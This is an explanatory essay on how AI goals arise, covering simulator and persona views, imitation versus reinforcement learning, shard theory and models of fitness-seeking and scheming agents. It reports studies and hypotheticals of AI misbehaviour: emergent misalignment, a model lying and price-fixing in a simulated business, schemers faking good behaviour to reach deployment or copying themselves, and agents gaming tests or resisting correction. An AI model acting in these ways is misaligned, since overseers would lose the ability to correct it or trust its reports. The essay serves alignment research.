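Drexler would keep AI systems from having lasting goals by limiting their tasks. A network trained only to predict text may lack such goals for a different reason, which is that its training doesn't depend on the effects of its predictions. Yet it can produce the words of someone pursuing a goal, and if software acts on those words, the result can be hard to distinguish from an agent. On this view, advanced AI will be a far more capable network of this kind, with further training that determines whom it imitates. Whether that is possible depends mainly on how capable a system can become by learning from what people have written.

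### How a predictor can act like an agent

A text predictor takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, the network receives a penalty of −log(p) for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. Suppose that "the getaway car was" continues with "red" in 70% of similar documents and with "blue" in the other 30%. A network that predicts these percentages has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives "red" 99% and "blue" 1% has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is very large whenever the word is "blue". Training therefore favours the network whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whereas an agent that earned a point for each correct guess would say "red" every time.

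To write text, software picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Suppose the passage is an email from a hospital administrator who needs a bed for a patient by evening. In a realistic continuation, she asks the other wards, and if they are full she tries another hospital. To predict this, the network has to represent what she wants, what she knows and what she is likely to try next. If software sent her emails, the patient might get a bed. But the network would just as readily predict the emails of an official who wanted to keep the patient out.

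In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus proposed thinking of such a network as a simulator. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern how a person behaves without having that person's aims. In this view, the network is a rule for how a text develops, and the rule produces the characters in the text. Characters with opposing goals can appear at once, and all of them can vanish when the scene changes.

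Janus argued, on the model of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. A network that gets better at prediction therefore doesn't necessarily get better at pursuing goals. For example, a network that improves at predicting a beginner's chess games will predict the blunders more accurately.

Some people describe the network as an agent whose only goal is to predict well. Janus points out that such an agent would have a reason to steer conversations towards predictable text, improve itself and stay switched on. The network has no chance to learn any of this during pretraining, because the next passage comes from the dataset whatever the network predicted before.

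Calling a network a "simulator" means only that the text develops as a simulated process would, whatever happens inside the network. Some readers mistakenly took the word to mean that the network contains a model of the whole world and runs it forward. Another reader objected that the training method can't settle what a trained network is like, because that is an empirical matter. This objection matters for current models, which developers train a great deal after pretraining.

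### How later training selects a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to finished AI assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is mainly dealing with that character.

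In the strictest version of the idea, each training example works as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

Suppose the network assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 5% to it being a malicious one. A careful programmer would leave a security hole in the code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 60% of the time. Training now rewards an answer with a security hole. Multiplying each character's probability by its chance of writing such an answer gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for the careful programmer and 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 for the malicious one. The probability of a malicious character therefore rises from 5% to 0.03 / (0.0095 + 0.03), or about 76%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both programmers would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probability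 would have stayed near 5%.

Experiments have produced the same pattern. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The same training did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to a child who learns to bully by being praised for bullying and a child who learns to act by being praised for playing a bully in a school play.

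Researchers have also found traces of the characters inside networks. Wang and colleagues identified a feature in GPT-4o that controls this spread of bad behaviour. Strengthening the feature worsens the behaviour, and suppressing it improves the behaviour. The feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that represents being an AI assistant. This direction exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

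These findings make it likely that later training builds on characters the network had already learned, though it may add other things too. Marks and colleagues regard the strictest version of this view as somewhat too strong. They also warn that features from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence for the view look stronger than it is.

### Whose goals they are

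If the persona selection model is right, an assistant's goals belong to the character the network plays and resemble the goals of people or fictional AIs. In one test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the network probably produced a secret goal that suited an AI character.

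A developer could therefore change an assistant's goals by changing the network's pretraining data. When Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to a pretraining dataset, the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect.

On this view, dangerous goals would also be familiar. Marks and colleagues expect them to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. This is more reassuring than an alien drive, but human-like characters can do a lot of harm. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A character with a goal also has the reasons Bostrom describes to acquire resources and stay switched on, though how strongly it acts on them depends on what sort of character it is.

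The network might also have goals that belong to no character. Some people picture it as a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a possibility in between. If a developer trains a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch to a different character whenever the user seems bored. None of the characters wants to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole reliably prolongs it, much as the cancer institute's services came to seek the committee's approval.

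Switching between characters could even make a system deceptive when none of the characters lies. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate Alice lying, or it might switch to Bob for that subject, who would truthfully say he doesn't know. In the second case, the system would still mislead its user, but a search for dishonest intentions in the characters would find none.

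The experiments don't settle which view is right. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a programmer's file and continued the file. A model with its own aims would presumably have acted more purposefully.

A coin-toss test suggests the opposite. In the test's text, a user says that a coin toss will decide the next task, with heads for a probability exercise and tails for a program to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained network behind it typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin, which the Assistant doesn't control. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's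 traits may affect everything the network writes.

In the *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the idea, Anthropic is confident that characters are an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that they explain everything or that the account will stay accurate as later training gets longer and more intensive. Marks and colleagues had no sense that it became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training. They did not measure this, but they work closely with the models.

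### Predicting people who have goals

Wei Dai questioned whether the difference between a predictor and an agent matters in practice. Shah had given a system that imitates people as an example of an agent without goals of its own. Dai replied that such a system will face situations that nobody has recorded. To predict what a goal-directed person would do there, it seems to need the same computation as the person, which involves representing the goal, considering the options and choosing one. If it can't do that, it will fail in new situations and isn't much of an agent.

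Shah accepted that imitating a person brings in whatever goal-directedness the person has. But he thought his assistant would help with whatever goal he was pursuing and switch goals when he did. Unlike the coffee-fetching robot, it would have no reason to prevent a change to its goal.

Another participant pointed out that this works only if the assistant keeps learning from Shah. A network trained while he pursued X and then frozen would keep pursuing X after he changed his mind, unless it had also learned how he makes such decisions. Shah said he was thinking of a system that keeps learning. He added that an imitator could be unsure what he would do, and could find out before it seized some new kind of resource. He admitted that an imitator built with the methods of the time would just extrapolate, and might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody else could have it.

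As a person becomes more capable, she gets better at reaching her goals, whereas a system that imitates her only gets better at predicting her, including her limits and mistakes. A perfect imitation of a cautious accountant would be equally cautious. This is a good reason to doubt that better prediction alone would produce a runaway optimiser, but it doesn't remove Dai's difficulty. A network that can compute what goal-directed people would do can also produce a character more cunning than any of them, if someone asks for one.

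### When the best answer is an agent

Veedrac, another pseudonymous writer, argues that even a system with no goals can set a dangerous search in motion. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a language model with better intuition than any person but no memory, no plans and no wish to affect anything. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would do the following:

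1. Ask the model for a list of ways to get paperclips.
2. For each idea, ask the model to write code that carries it out.
3. Run the code.

The model's training favoured good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. The model has no hidden motive, but the program is an agent because it has a goal and looks for ways to reach it.

In the story, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had. The code might crash, or place a few unwanted orders. Or one of the many calls to the model might suggest coordinating the attempts better and supply code to do it. In that case, the programs begin to rewrite the instructions they send to the model and spread to the owner's other computers. One branch starts to store its results in a database, outperforms the others and shuts them down. All the improvement takes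 place in the programs around the model, which never changes.

Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can recommend calling a different model. Asking only for advice on building a paperclip factory may not help either, if the best factory depends on an invention that could kill everyone. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers to general questions, and that agents are only the most accessible way of turning those answers into harm.

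The argument depends on what pushes the model toward good answers. A pure predictor gives the answer that a person would probably have written, and few people would answer a question about paperclips with a program that calls an AI repeatedly. The model in the story has also been trained to be helpful, and the more strongly such training rewards results, the better the argument applies. The story also needs a model whose code works without supervision and an owner who runs it. Owners already do this on purpose whenever they run a language-model agent. So even if a predictor has no goals, people can build an agent from it with very little work, as they could with Bengio's Scientist AI.

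### How far human text can take a system

One of Janus's readers argued that predictors lack search, using the example of a network trained on medical textbooks. If someone asks the network for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most probable continuation resembles what people have already said about curing it. Finding a cure that nobody has described requires generating possible cures and working out which would succeed.

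Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A network predicting the page sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With larger numbers, no person could do this. The writers' abilities therefore don't limit how much there is to learn from a text, though a network may never learn the hardest parts.

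Data can also contain regularities that no person put there. Networks trained on protein sequences learn to predict proteins without copying an expert. But most of what language models learn comes from people, because people produced most of the text.

Janus went further and claimed that a predictor can far outperform the examples it learned from. Janus cited Decision Transformer, a network that learns to play games and control simulated robots by predicting recorded actions, and said it had matched the best methods of its kind after training on random behaviour. A researcher whose team had tested the system corrected this. On simulated robots, the team found that training on random behaviour gave only 4% of the performance of training on expert examples. So the quality of the examples mattered a great deal, at least for that system.

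Another participant in these debates expected AI trained by imitation to match the best humans but not go far beyond them. Such a system would be superhuman in one sense, because no person is as good as the best lawyer, the best chemist and the best programmer at once. It would also count as advanced AI, so the limits of imitation matter more for later progress than for whether imitation can produce advanced AI.

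### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and how far the models can go depends partly on what reinforcement learning does. If it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, the models will stay close to what people have written, and Byrnes would expect them to fall short of superintelligence. If it creates new abilities, the models can go further, but less of what they do will come from imitating people.

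In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes takes the first position. He cites Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and colleagues, who all played down the role of reinforcement learning in 2025. One way to test his claim is to give the pretrained model more attempts. Suppose it solves a certain problem once in 200 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to nine times in ten. If the pretrained model makes 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. In this case, reinforcement learning made correct answers more common, but the pretrained model could already produce them.

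The distinction is harder to draw for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps of this kind, and one mistake ruins it. The trained model's chance of finishing is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The pretrained model's chance is 1 in 200^20, or about 1 in 10^46, so no realistic number of complete attempts would succeed. But if something could check each step, the pretrained model would need only about 200 attempts per step, or 4,000 in all. This is why Byrnes asks for results that the pretrained model couldn't produce even with the cleverest sampling, and gives odds of 1 in 10^100 as an example.

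Direct evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining data. They also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who trained small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles that the models seemed to learn to solve from scratch. That result shows what further training can add, but not necessarily what reinforcement learning adds. Reinforcement learning can certainly create ability where none existed. In 2017, Silver and colleagues used it to train randomly initialized networks to superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go without any human games.

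A reader told Byrnes that studies from 2025 might not apply for long, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes answered that a larger share of the computing power needn't mean a larger share of the learning. Pretraining corrects the network at every token, while a reinforcement learning attempt scored 1 or 0 yields at most one bit of information, however long it is. Another reader agreed that computing power was the wrong measure and suggested counting the training signal instead.

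Byrnes is probably right that pretraining supplied most of the abilities of the models in those studies, but that doesn't mean it always will. Board games are unusually suitable for reinforcement learning because they have clear rules and a definite winner, and some parts of intellectual work share these features.

Mathematics shows most clearly that a system's result can have several sources, even when nobody has written down the answer before. When a system solves an open problem, pretraining can supply known techniques, search can try them in new combinations, and a checker, such as a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can pick out the attempts that work. If a system finds a proof on its thousandth attempt by joining two techniques from different fields, the search found the result using techniques that people supplied. To judge what such a proof shows about whether the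 system can go beyond human text, one would need to know how many attempts it made, whether a person suggested the approach, and who checked the result.

This kind of success would be evidence against treating imitation and search as strict alternatives, because the system would need both. The search would be consequentialist only in a very limited sense, since it would keep whatever passes the checker and would not benefit from money or power. If developers then trained the model on the new proofs, it would learn something that no person had written. The method is weaker where no checker exists. A program can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a new definition is worth having or that a conjecture deserves ten years of work.

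### The sealed box

Byrnes's sealed-box test requires language models to invent whole new fields. One reader objected that people would pass, since they have already done this once. By this argument, a perfect imitation of people would also pass, so a language model that fails is a poor imitation.

Byrnes answered that language models imitate what people are like at a given moment, not how they change. A model can write like Joe before or after he spends a month studying category theory. But it can't reproduce the process that turned the first Joe into the second, at least not for a subject missing from its training data. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand students learning category theory would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that doesn't exist yet.

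Byrnes thinks people do this partly by reinforcement learning. A mathematician who tries a strategy on a problem and fails becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. Byrnes believes all expertise depends on countless small changes of this kind. These changes happen in the brain, and text records only some of their results.

Another reader suggested that a model could think at length, write down its best conclusions and train on them. Byrnes expected errors to accumulate here too. He assumed people were already trying this and would find out how well it works. If it did lead to superintelligence, he said, that might be good news compared with what he expects.

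His objection is weaker where mistakes are easy to detect. In mathematics, a proof checker could stop false results from entering the training data, so errors needn't accumulate. Byrnes's worry that any such test becomes the system's objective seems less serious when the test is only whether a proof is valid. But a civilisation in a box would also have to decide what to study, which machines to build and how to organise itself, and no simple program can check those decisions.

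One reader pointed out that people also learn by being surprised, without imitating anyone or pursuing a result. The models in the box could do the same. If they predicted that a bridge would hold and it fell, they could correct their understanding of bridges with the same kind of learning they used on text. The box would then contain a source of truth that isn't a goal. This reply is promising, but it doesn't explain why the models would build the bridge. Like the laboratory that tests vaccines at different temperatures, they would learn far faster if they chose their experiments well, which requires looking ahead to what each one would reveal.

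Systems that fail this test could still help build one that passes. Byrnes expects language models to be useful tools for the people who discover the next paradigm, though he doubts the models will discover it themselves. A reader hoped language models would also help make the new systems safe. Byrnes replied that people could already be doing that work, but perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making reinforcement-learning agents powerful than into making them safe. He saw no reason for that ratio to change when language models do the research.

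## The view that trained agents will have many drives that depend on context

Byrnes expects strong reinforcement learning to produce a single-minded planner. But Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 that reward makes particular behaviour more likely in particular situations, and that long training leaves an agent with many separate drives. Such an agent might tidy a room, write an honest report and cheat on a coding test without having one goal behind all three.

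### One drive over five episodes

Suppose the trash-collecting robot from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* begins with a weak tendency, of strength w, to grab any can it sees and drop it in the bin. When a can is in view, the robot does this with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

If it earns a reward r by doing so, a simple learning rule makes the tendency stronger:

w ← w + α × r × (1 − p)

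Here α controls the size of the change. With α = 2 and a reward of 1 for each can, five episodes might go like this:

1. The robot sees a can. Since w is −2.2, it has a 10% chance of grabbing it. It rolls past and earns nothing, so w stays the same.
2. It sees another can and happens to grab it. The reward raises w by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the chance of grabbing the next can rises to 40%.
3. It grabs a can again. This time w rises by 1.2, and the chance rises to 69%.
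4. The room contains no cans, but the battery is low and the robot earns a reward for reaching its charger. This strengthens a separate tendency and leaves w alone.
5. It grabs another can. Now w rises by only 0.6, and the chance reaches 81%.

The robot never thought about reward in these episodes, so training could not strengthen such thoughts. Suppose it later learns that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Turner argues that if the robot wants cans in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of collecting cans. Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

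A common objection is that training selects for reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. A robot that wanted reward and a robot that wanted cans in the bin would have earned the same score. Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the most rewarding behaviour, but only if the agent explores very widely. Turner notes that a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

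Turner's essay covers methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. The essay's argument applies less clearly to Byrnes's planner, whose critic learns to predict reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he assumed that an agent would develop other values before it knew what reward was. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. But he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an AI that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. He distinguishes that preference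 from finding an unintended way to do well, as a model does when it writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner call such drives "shards" and believe that human values consist of them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone whose brain produces reward when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and in time these thoughts form a lasting influence on the person's decisions in similar situations.

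A shard can begin as a reflex and become more like a goal. Pope and Turner describe a baby who enjoys juice and first learns to grab a pouch, then to search for one, and eventually to use a mental model of its surroundings to get one. An agent made of shards can therefore plan, but the goal it plans for depends on the situation. The robot might interrupt its trip to the charger for a can it sees in the corridor, yet ignore the same can if someone merely mentions it. Its preferences would then be hard to express as one fixed ranking of outcomes.

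The essay *Shard theory* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out "top-down influences", which may make the learning of values less local. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may at once change what she eats at home, at work and on holiday, without separate rewards in each place. Language models can also apply a written principle in situations where nobody trained them to follow it. So even if reward acts locally, an agent that understands general ideas may not keep its drives separate.

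### Danger without a utility maximiser

In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod drew on shard theory to question whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility. DragonGod knew of no training method that selects for utility maximisers and noted that evolution produced generally capable humans who aren't maximisers. DragonGod also suggested that selection for general ability might work against utility maximisation, in which case people might get a capable maximiser only by designing one explicitly. DragonGod said these conclusions were uncertain.

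DragonGod still regarded AI as an existential threat to humanity. A system without a utility function can pursue goals and have reason to gather resources. Power-seeking systems may also be more useful to their owners and better at spreading. People could lose control gradually as AI systems outcompete them. One reader agreed that utility maximisers weren't the main threat, but argued that utility maximisation still captures why choosing actions by their consequences is powerful.

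DragonGod is right that the argument for danger works without a utility function, but it still requires a lasting drive. A robot that thinks about trash only when it sees some has no reason to secure its electricity supply for next year. A robot with a drive to keep the whole city clean would have a reason, even if it also had many harmless habits.

### The debate over wrapper minds

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes an assumption behind much of the writing on dangerous AI, that the AI will have one permanent goal in an outer "wrapper", which controls when it uses each of its abilities. The goal doesn't explain those abilities. An AI that wants paperclips still needs a separate ability to search for winning moves in order to win at chess. Nostalgebraist asks why an AI would need a wrapper at all if the separate abilities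 are what let it succeed at tasks. People plan in many areas of life, but their goals change, and they often welcome the change.

One answer to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that learning systems have a range of possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as the systems encounter new situations. An AI like this would probably be morally uncertain by default, as people are. The answer expresses more doubt that people could talk a much more intelligent AI into changing its mind.

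Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimisers, trained networks that run their own internal search for ways to meet an objective. Such a network would be a wrapper mind if its search governed everything it did and its objective never changed. But a network could also search only within some tasks, with a different objective in each, so the possibility of learned search doesn't settle whether trained agents will be wrapper minds.

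Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that varied training pushes agents towards a single goal. Let R be whatever training rewards. In a few familiar settings, a collection of habits can score as well on R as a system that pursues R, and will work faster. But every habit fails in some setting. The can-grabbing robot will do badly in a warehouse where the cans are merchandise. If training keeps moving the agent to new settings, it will correct one habit after another until the agent represents R and pursues it, because nothing else works in every setting.

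Ruthenis thinks further training would remove the agent's other goals, because some episodes leave it with so few resources that any distraction makes it fail. Training can prepare it for these episodes only by making it pursue R as hard as possible all the time. Ruthenis is claiming that training pushes in this direction, and accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development and that the process may stop halfway, as it did in humans.

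A reader objected that an agent that wants something else, X, can work out what R is and pursue it for as long as training lasts, so good performance doesn't show that R is its goal. The reader added that an agent can also avoid correction in other ways, such as by not trying anything new or by escaping from the training process. The reader also worried that the argument was circular, because if an agent trained on a million varied tasks still doesn't pursue R, Ruthenis can always say that the tasks weren't varied enough.

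Ruthenis then gave a better version of the argument. An agent in a sufficiently complicated world can't store a habit for every situation, so it needs a way to invent new ones. This mechanism must be able to override old habits when they stop working, and training will favour new habits that serve R. The reader accepted that a capable agent must be able to invent habits, but not that this ability must control the agent. The agent's ordinary drives could stay in control and trigger the ability in unfamiliar situations, much as people stop to think and then return to their routine.

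The reader seems right that an agent can think of new methods without having one permanent goal. But as Ruthenis points out, narrow drives alone don't help an agent in situations for which it hasn't yet learned any.

### A causal graph for a coding agent

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts reward-seekers, single-goal agents and bundles of drives into one framework. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect what the AI does, such as the robot's tendency to grab cans. A pattern has more influence if removing it would change the AI's actions more, or in more contexts. A pattern is a motivation if it favours actions because they are likely to bring about some result, which can be as small as a closing bracket in a line of code.

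According to Mallen, two things determine which patterns an AI ends up with. One is how much the behaviour that a pattern produces causes training to keep the pattern, which he calls its fitness. The other is how likely the pattern was for reasons apart from its behaviour. To work out fitness, Mallen draws a graph of causes and effects. His example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates the answer:

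1. The agent's actions affect how many correct tests the program passes, how many faulty tests it passes, and what score the reward model gives.
2. These results add up to the reward for the episode.
3. The reward affects how much influence the patterns behind those actions have when the developer puts the agent to work.
4. That influence affects the world later on, including, for example, how many paperclips people or machines make.

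The graph also has a side branch, because a computer records the reward in a log file. Suppose an agent wants the number in the log to be high. If it can edit the file, it will, but that won't lead training to preserve this motivation. If it can't, it has to write programs that score well, and training will strengthen the motivation. So a motivation's fitness can depend on what the agent is able to do.

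Suppose the agent has to write a program that faces ten tests, one of which is faulty and rejects correct programs. The agent can pass the faulty test only by adding a special case to its code. The reward model gives 4 points to an answer that admits a failed test and 5 to one that reports complete success. Agents with different motivations might score as follows:

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total reward |
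|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the user intended | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Paperclips in the distant future | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| To pass every test and to please the reader | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The agent that wants reward is a fitness-seeker, Mallen's term for an AI that aims at influence in deployment or at a close cause of it. The agent that wants paperclips is a schemer. It earns reward to survive training and reach deployment, where it can make more paperclips. The agent with two drives is a "kludge", a mixture of motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Nobody could tell the three agents apart by their training scores.

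The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge may behave very differently afterwards. The fitness-seeker will probably keep doing whatever seems likely to earn a reward. The schemer will try to gain power over the long term, since power helps with almost any lasting goal. The kludge's behaviour depends on which drives it has. One that wants to pass tests and please readers might continue much as before, but some mixtures include a drive that would lead the agent to try to take over the world once it could.

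Mallen qualifies the claim that all three score equally well. A schemer may give up some influence for a better way to reach its goal, for example by copying itself to another computer. It may also mistake a trap for a real opportunity, and training would then weaken it. Schemers also needn't have a single goal, since an AI could scheme for animal welfare in conversations about animals and for something else in other contexts.

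The agent that does what the user intended has the lowest score because the reward is flawed. Developers can correct the faulty test or improve the reward model. They can also change the training instructions, a method called inoculation prompting. If the instructions tell the agent to pass every test by any means, an obedient agent will also add the special case and score 15, without learning to disobey.

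### What decides between equally successful motives

When several motives earn equal reward, other factors determine which one the agent develops. Mallen calls these factors implicit priors, by analogy with prior probabilities in statistics.

Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers, because one goal that applies everywhere may need fewer of the network's parameters than separate drives for coding, correspondence and research. But a mixture of drives is faster, because it takes less reasoning to act on them. A schemer that wants paperclips has to work out that getting them depends on being deployed, that deployment depends on getting reward, and that reward depends on passing the tests. A reward-seeker can skip most of this reasoning, and an agent that simply wants to pass tests can skip all of it. Mallen adds that schemers and fitness-seekers could also rely on quick habits most of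 the time and consult their goal only when it made a difference.

One reason to expect schemers is that many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking. An AI that wanted paperclips, statues, knowledge or countless other things in the distant future would have a reason to do well in training. One reader objected that we can't conclude anything from the number of goals unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. This objection is hard to answer, because a million goals that training almost never produces could together be less likely than one that it produces easily.

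Learning to imitate humans can favour the motives the developer intended. A pretrained network can already play helpful, honest characters, and developers describe the character they want at length. Mallen thinks many current models finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. He therefore doesn't expect dangerous AI to behave in whatever way earns the most reward. A motive that earns slightly less can still prevail if it was much more likely when reinforcement learning began.

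This advantage shrinks as training continues. Suppose each round multiplies every motive's influence in proportion to its score in the table, and the intended motive starts with 95% of the influence while the other three share 5%. After 20 rounds, the intended motive's weight relative to the others has been multiplied by (13/15)^20, or about 0.057, which leaves it with about 52% of the influence. After 50 rounds it has about 1.5%. The other three get the same reward, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same throughout training. Real training is much less regular, but the example shows why the effect of imitation can fade while simplicity or speed continues to matter.

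The order of events may also have a lasting effect. An agent that tries a crude trick early and gets caught may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Mallen considers this somewhat plausible and says his model would be a poor guide if so. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 study of simulated learning, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, where the strategies a model happens to explore first can heavily influence what it learns.

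### Varied and narrow training

Mallen gives a more modest version of Ruthenis's argument. Suppose a coding agent gets its first task in contract law. Its drive to pass tests doesn't help, but it can work out what the grader would reward. If it acts on this and scores well, training strengthens its interest in what graders reward. That interest will help again when the next task is in accounting, whereas a habit specific to contracts would not. Many kinds of task therefore strengthen general motives, much as a language model learns general rules of grammar because they improve its predictions in millions of documents.

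Narrow training doesn't create this pressure, because an agent that is scored in only a few ways can do perfectly well with one drive for each. Mallen thinks this is highly plausible. Language models memorise some passages as well as learning general rules, and one reader mentioned research suggesting that larger models memorise more of their training text. So general and specific tendencies can grow together.

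This version avoids the weakest step in Ruthenis's argument, which is the claim that varied training produces an agent with R as its goal. A long-term desire for paperclips is also general, since it gives the agent a reason to work out what each new grader rewards. Varied training might therefore turn an agent with a mixture of drives into either a fitness-seeker or a schemer.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of this idea into equations. Let p be the probability that an AI reasons about how its work will be scored and acts on that reasoning. Let s be its average reward when it does so, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is

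p × s + (1 − p) × l

Suppose that s = 0.8 and l = 0.5, so reasoning about the score helps, but that the AI does it only 1% of the time. Training can make this reasoning more common or improve the local skill. In a simple version of the model, the initial pressures towards each are:

- towards reward-seeking: p × (1 − p) × (s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.003
- towards a better local skill: (1 − p) × l × (1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

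The pressure on the local skill is about 83 times as strong. On a single kind of task, the AI will probably become skilled before it becomes a reward-seeker, and thinking about the score will no longer give it an advantage.

Now suppose the AI trains on 100 kinds of task, and that the habit of reasoning about the score carries over fully from each to the others, while the local skills don't carry over at all. The pressure towards reward-seeking is then 100 times as strong, or about 0.3, and exceeds the pressure on each local skill. If the AI had started out thinking about the score only 0.1% of the time, it would need more than 800 kinds of task to reach the same point.

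The simulations in *Physics of RL* follow such pressures throughout training, with up to 10,000 environments, and show the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. The boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This relationship also appears when the environments differ from one another and skills carry over more easily between similar ones.

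These results come from equations rather than from trained AIs. They also assume that thinking about the score helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. One reader thought it quite plausible that drives tied to a context make the best strategies easier to find and learn, which would favour the mixture. The essay proposes testing the assumptions on small language models in which researchers can measure each quantity separately. Until someone does this, the model is a reason to take the effect of variety seriously, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how much variety would be enough.

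### Kinds of fitness-seeker

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen argues that reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeking AI might want. Another is the "return" on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less. An AI that wants return behaves identically to one that wants reward if it gets a single reward at the end of an episode, as language models usually do. The two can behave differently when different actions earn separate rewards. An AI that cares only about its current action may also find it harder to take over, because it would have to keep cooperating with the plan in later actions, when its interests would be different.

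An "influence-seeker" wants its own tendencies to keep shaping what the AI does, even if this means giving up reward. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they give the AI real control over its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it the truth about the situation. A reward-seeker that believes them will set the reward to its maximum, even though this reveals what it wants. An influence-seeker or a schemer will behave well so that the developers keep it.

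Developers test an AI before releasing it, and if they dislike the result they change the training and try again, a step the basic graph leaves out. This removes reward-seekers that the tests expose, but it can leave influence-seekers and schemers in place. If developers train against a reward-seeker's failures, it might also learn to disbelieve honest tests. Mallen warns that keeping the tests out of training isn't enough to prevent this, because other changes to training can make an AI better at gaming tests or avoiding notice. He thinks developers may need to study carefully why a change improved the results, but competition may tempt them to train until the warning signs disappear.

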